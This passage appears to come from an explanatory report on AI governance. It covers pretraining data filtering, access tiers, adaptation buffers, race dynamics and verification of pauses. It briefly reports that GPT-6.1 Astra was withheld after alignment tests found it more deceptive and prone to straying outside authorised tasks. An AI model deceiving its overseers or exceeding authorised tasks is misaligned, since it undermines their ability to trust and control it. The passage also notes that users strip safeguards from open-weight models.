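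The removal was fairly durable. The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats, which was more than ten times better than existing methods that act after the main training. But they could still use dangerous information in a prompt, so a model with a search engine might recover much of what the filter removed.

Anthropic's experiment in 2025 had a smaller effect. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Both experiments used models far weaker than Astra, which might be able to work out missing facts from the ordinary biology it had learned.

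Unlike refusals and access rules, filtering still works after someone downloads the weights. It is much less promising for hacking, because hacking draws on the same skills as programming. Delaying one capability can also accidentally make it arrive with another. For example, if filtering raised the level at which models become dangerous in biology from 100 points to 110, that capability would arrive in the same month as hacking.

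### Who may use a finished model

A developer can also let a capability exist and control who uses it.

| Access | Example | Who can use the dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| General release without safeguards | Any open-weight model whose safeguards users have removed | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Release with blocked domains | Claude Fable 5 | Anyone who gets past the filters |
| Vetted access | Claude Mythos 5 | Approved users |
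| No release | GPT-6.1 Astra | The developer's staff, and anyone who steals the weights |

Blocked domains and vetted access can space out the release of abilities that came from the same training run. A company could open a model's biology abilities to researchers this year and its hacking abilities to security professionals next year.

Withholding a model delays all of its abilities together. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision kept a flawed model away from users but delayed new capabilities by only a few weeks.

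Governments can control access faster than they can pass laws. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because of officials' concerns. The White House had earlier opposed Anthropic's plan to give more people access to its Mythos model, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). Nolan says these interventions have few rules and little transparency, which makes them hard for companies to plan around. Amodei wants the government to have formal power to block dangerous models. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he warns that serious biological and autonomy risks may soon follow the hacking risks that Mythos revealed.

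### How long the buffer lasts

In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. The first developer to reach a capability usually spends a great deal, but the cost then falls and others follow. Toner argues that people should use the buffer to prepare, since they can't expect to stop the capability from spreading.

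Epoch AI estimates the open-weight lag at six to seven months in hacking and about four months in general capability, so the buffer now seems short. The time a model spends inside the laboratory before release may add a little. Four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI first suspected that the model warranted a Critical rating, so the buffer for that capability may be seven or eight months.

The time downloadable models take to catch up limits how much spacing a company can create by controlling access. If a developer holds back a capability for a year but a downloadable model matches it after six months, the effective delay is six months. If hacking and biology capabilities appear in one closed model on the same day, holding back hacking can make them reach the public at most six or seven months apart. Holding back biology instead would create a gap of at most about four months, if biology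 follows the general lag.

A company's filters don't protect anyone from a model that people run themselves, so most of the safeguards that must be ready when the buffer ends are outside AI companies. They include software patches, checks on people who order DNA, and stocks of medical supplies. The response to Mythos Preview showed that six months can be enough for companies with paid staff to patch their software, but not for many volunteer maintainers. Six months is also too short for most legislation.

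Developers may be able to lengthen the buffer by making their models harder to copy. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Chinese laboratories use *distillation*, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, to stay close behind American companies. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, so withholding one may slow them as well as users.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much imitation might matter. The follower's progress each month is

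its own research + 0.106 × its distance behind the leader.

At the start, imitation supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer, so a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. These figures describe a scenario and do not measure any real country. A leading company's published methods would also keep spreading even if it withheld its models.

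### Rivals who keep going

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the race to a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be safer if they slowed down. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the situation may be more hopeful. Suppose a country faces a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes, and that it values extinction at 0, a future it leads at 1, and a shared future at *v*.

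If the rival races, the country should race too, because racing and winning is worth 0.5 to it, while holding back is worth at most 0.4, even if it doesn't mind who leads. If the rival holds back, racing is still worth 0.5, but holding back is worth 0.9*v*, which is better if *v* is above 0.56. So each side may do best by copying the other, and a credible promise of restraint could change what both do. The promise won't be enough if one government wants to lead so badly that its *v* is below 0.56, or if it doesn't believe in the danger.

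There is little recent sign of states making such promises. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the US president turned down cooperation in October 2026, despite progress at a summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Six American technology companies had just signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the US approach as pressing ahead while companies police themselves.

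Carlsmith is more optimistic about regulation within a country, where a government can bind every company at once. A country can also use part of its lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. But Gan finds that slowing down unilaterally can backfire if the follower keeps racing. In his example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that one happens at all. The ceiling slows the leader mostly at the end, when the follower can catch up and both countries have highly dangerous systems.

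### Checking that others have stopped

Two countries that both want to slow down still need a way to detect cheating. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and companies train models only in audited facilities.

Gan asks how long such a pause could last. Chips keep accumulating during it, so the later a country secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up. In the example, the follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years in. The less time the leader has to react, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one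 of the countries.

| Conditions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

None of these reaches the 60 months that Plan A requires. The dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains and loses, so they are much less reliable than the mechanism behind them. A freeze on new chips would help here for the same reason it prevents an overhang.

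Limits on selected capabilities are harder to verify than a general pause. Inspectors can see whether a data centre is training a large model, but a permitted programming model and a forbidden hacking model might use the same chips and much of the same data. The restrictions that would separate capabilities most precisely are therefore likely to be the hardest to enforce between rivals. This gives an advantage to simpler plans such as MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would halt dangerous advances in AI while letting people keep using existing applications.

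Testers can look for particular capabilities if a company gives them access, but companies have commercial reasons to keep the results private. METR had unusually close access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. A rival government would probably want to see that evidence before agreeing to slow down.

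Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Outside evaluators embedded in each company would check the figures. Inspectors could learn from these measures that automated AI research was close, but not that a model was about to cross a threshold in biology or hacking.
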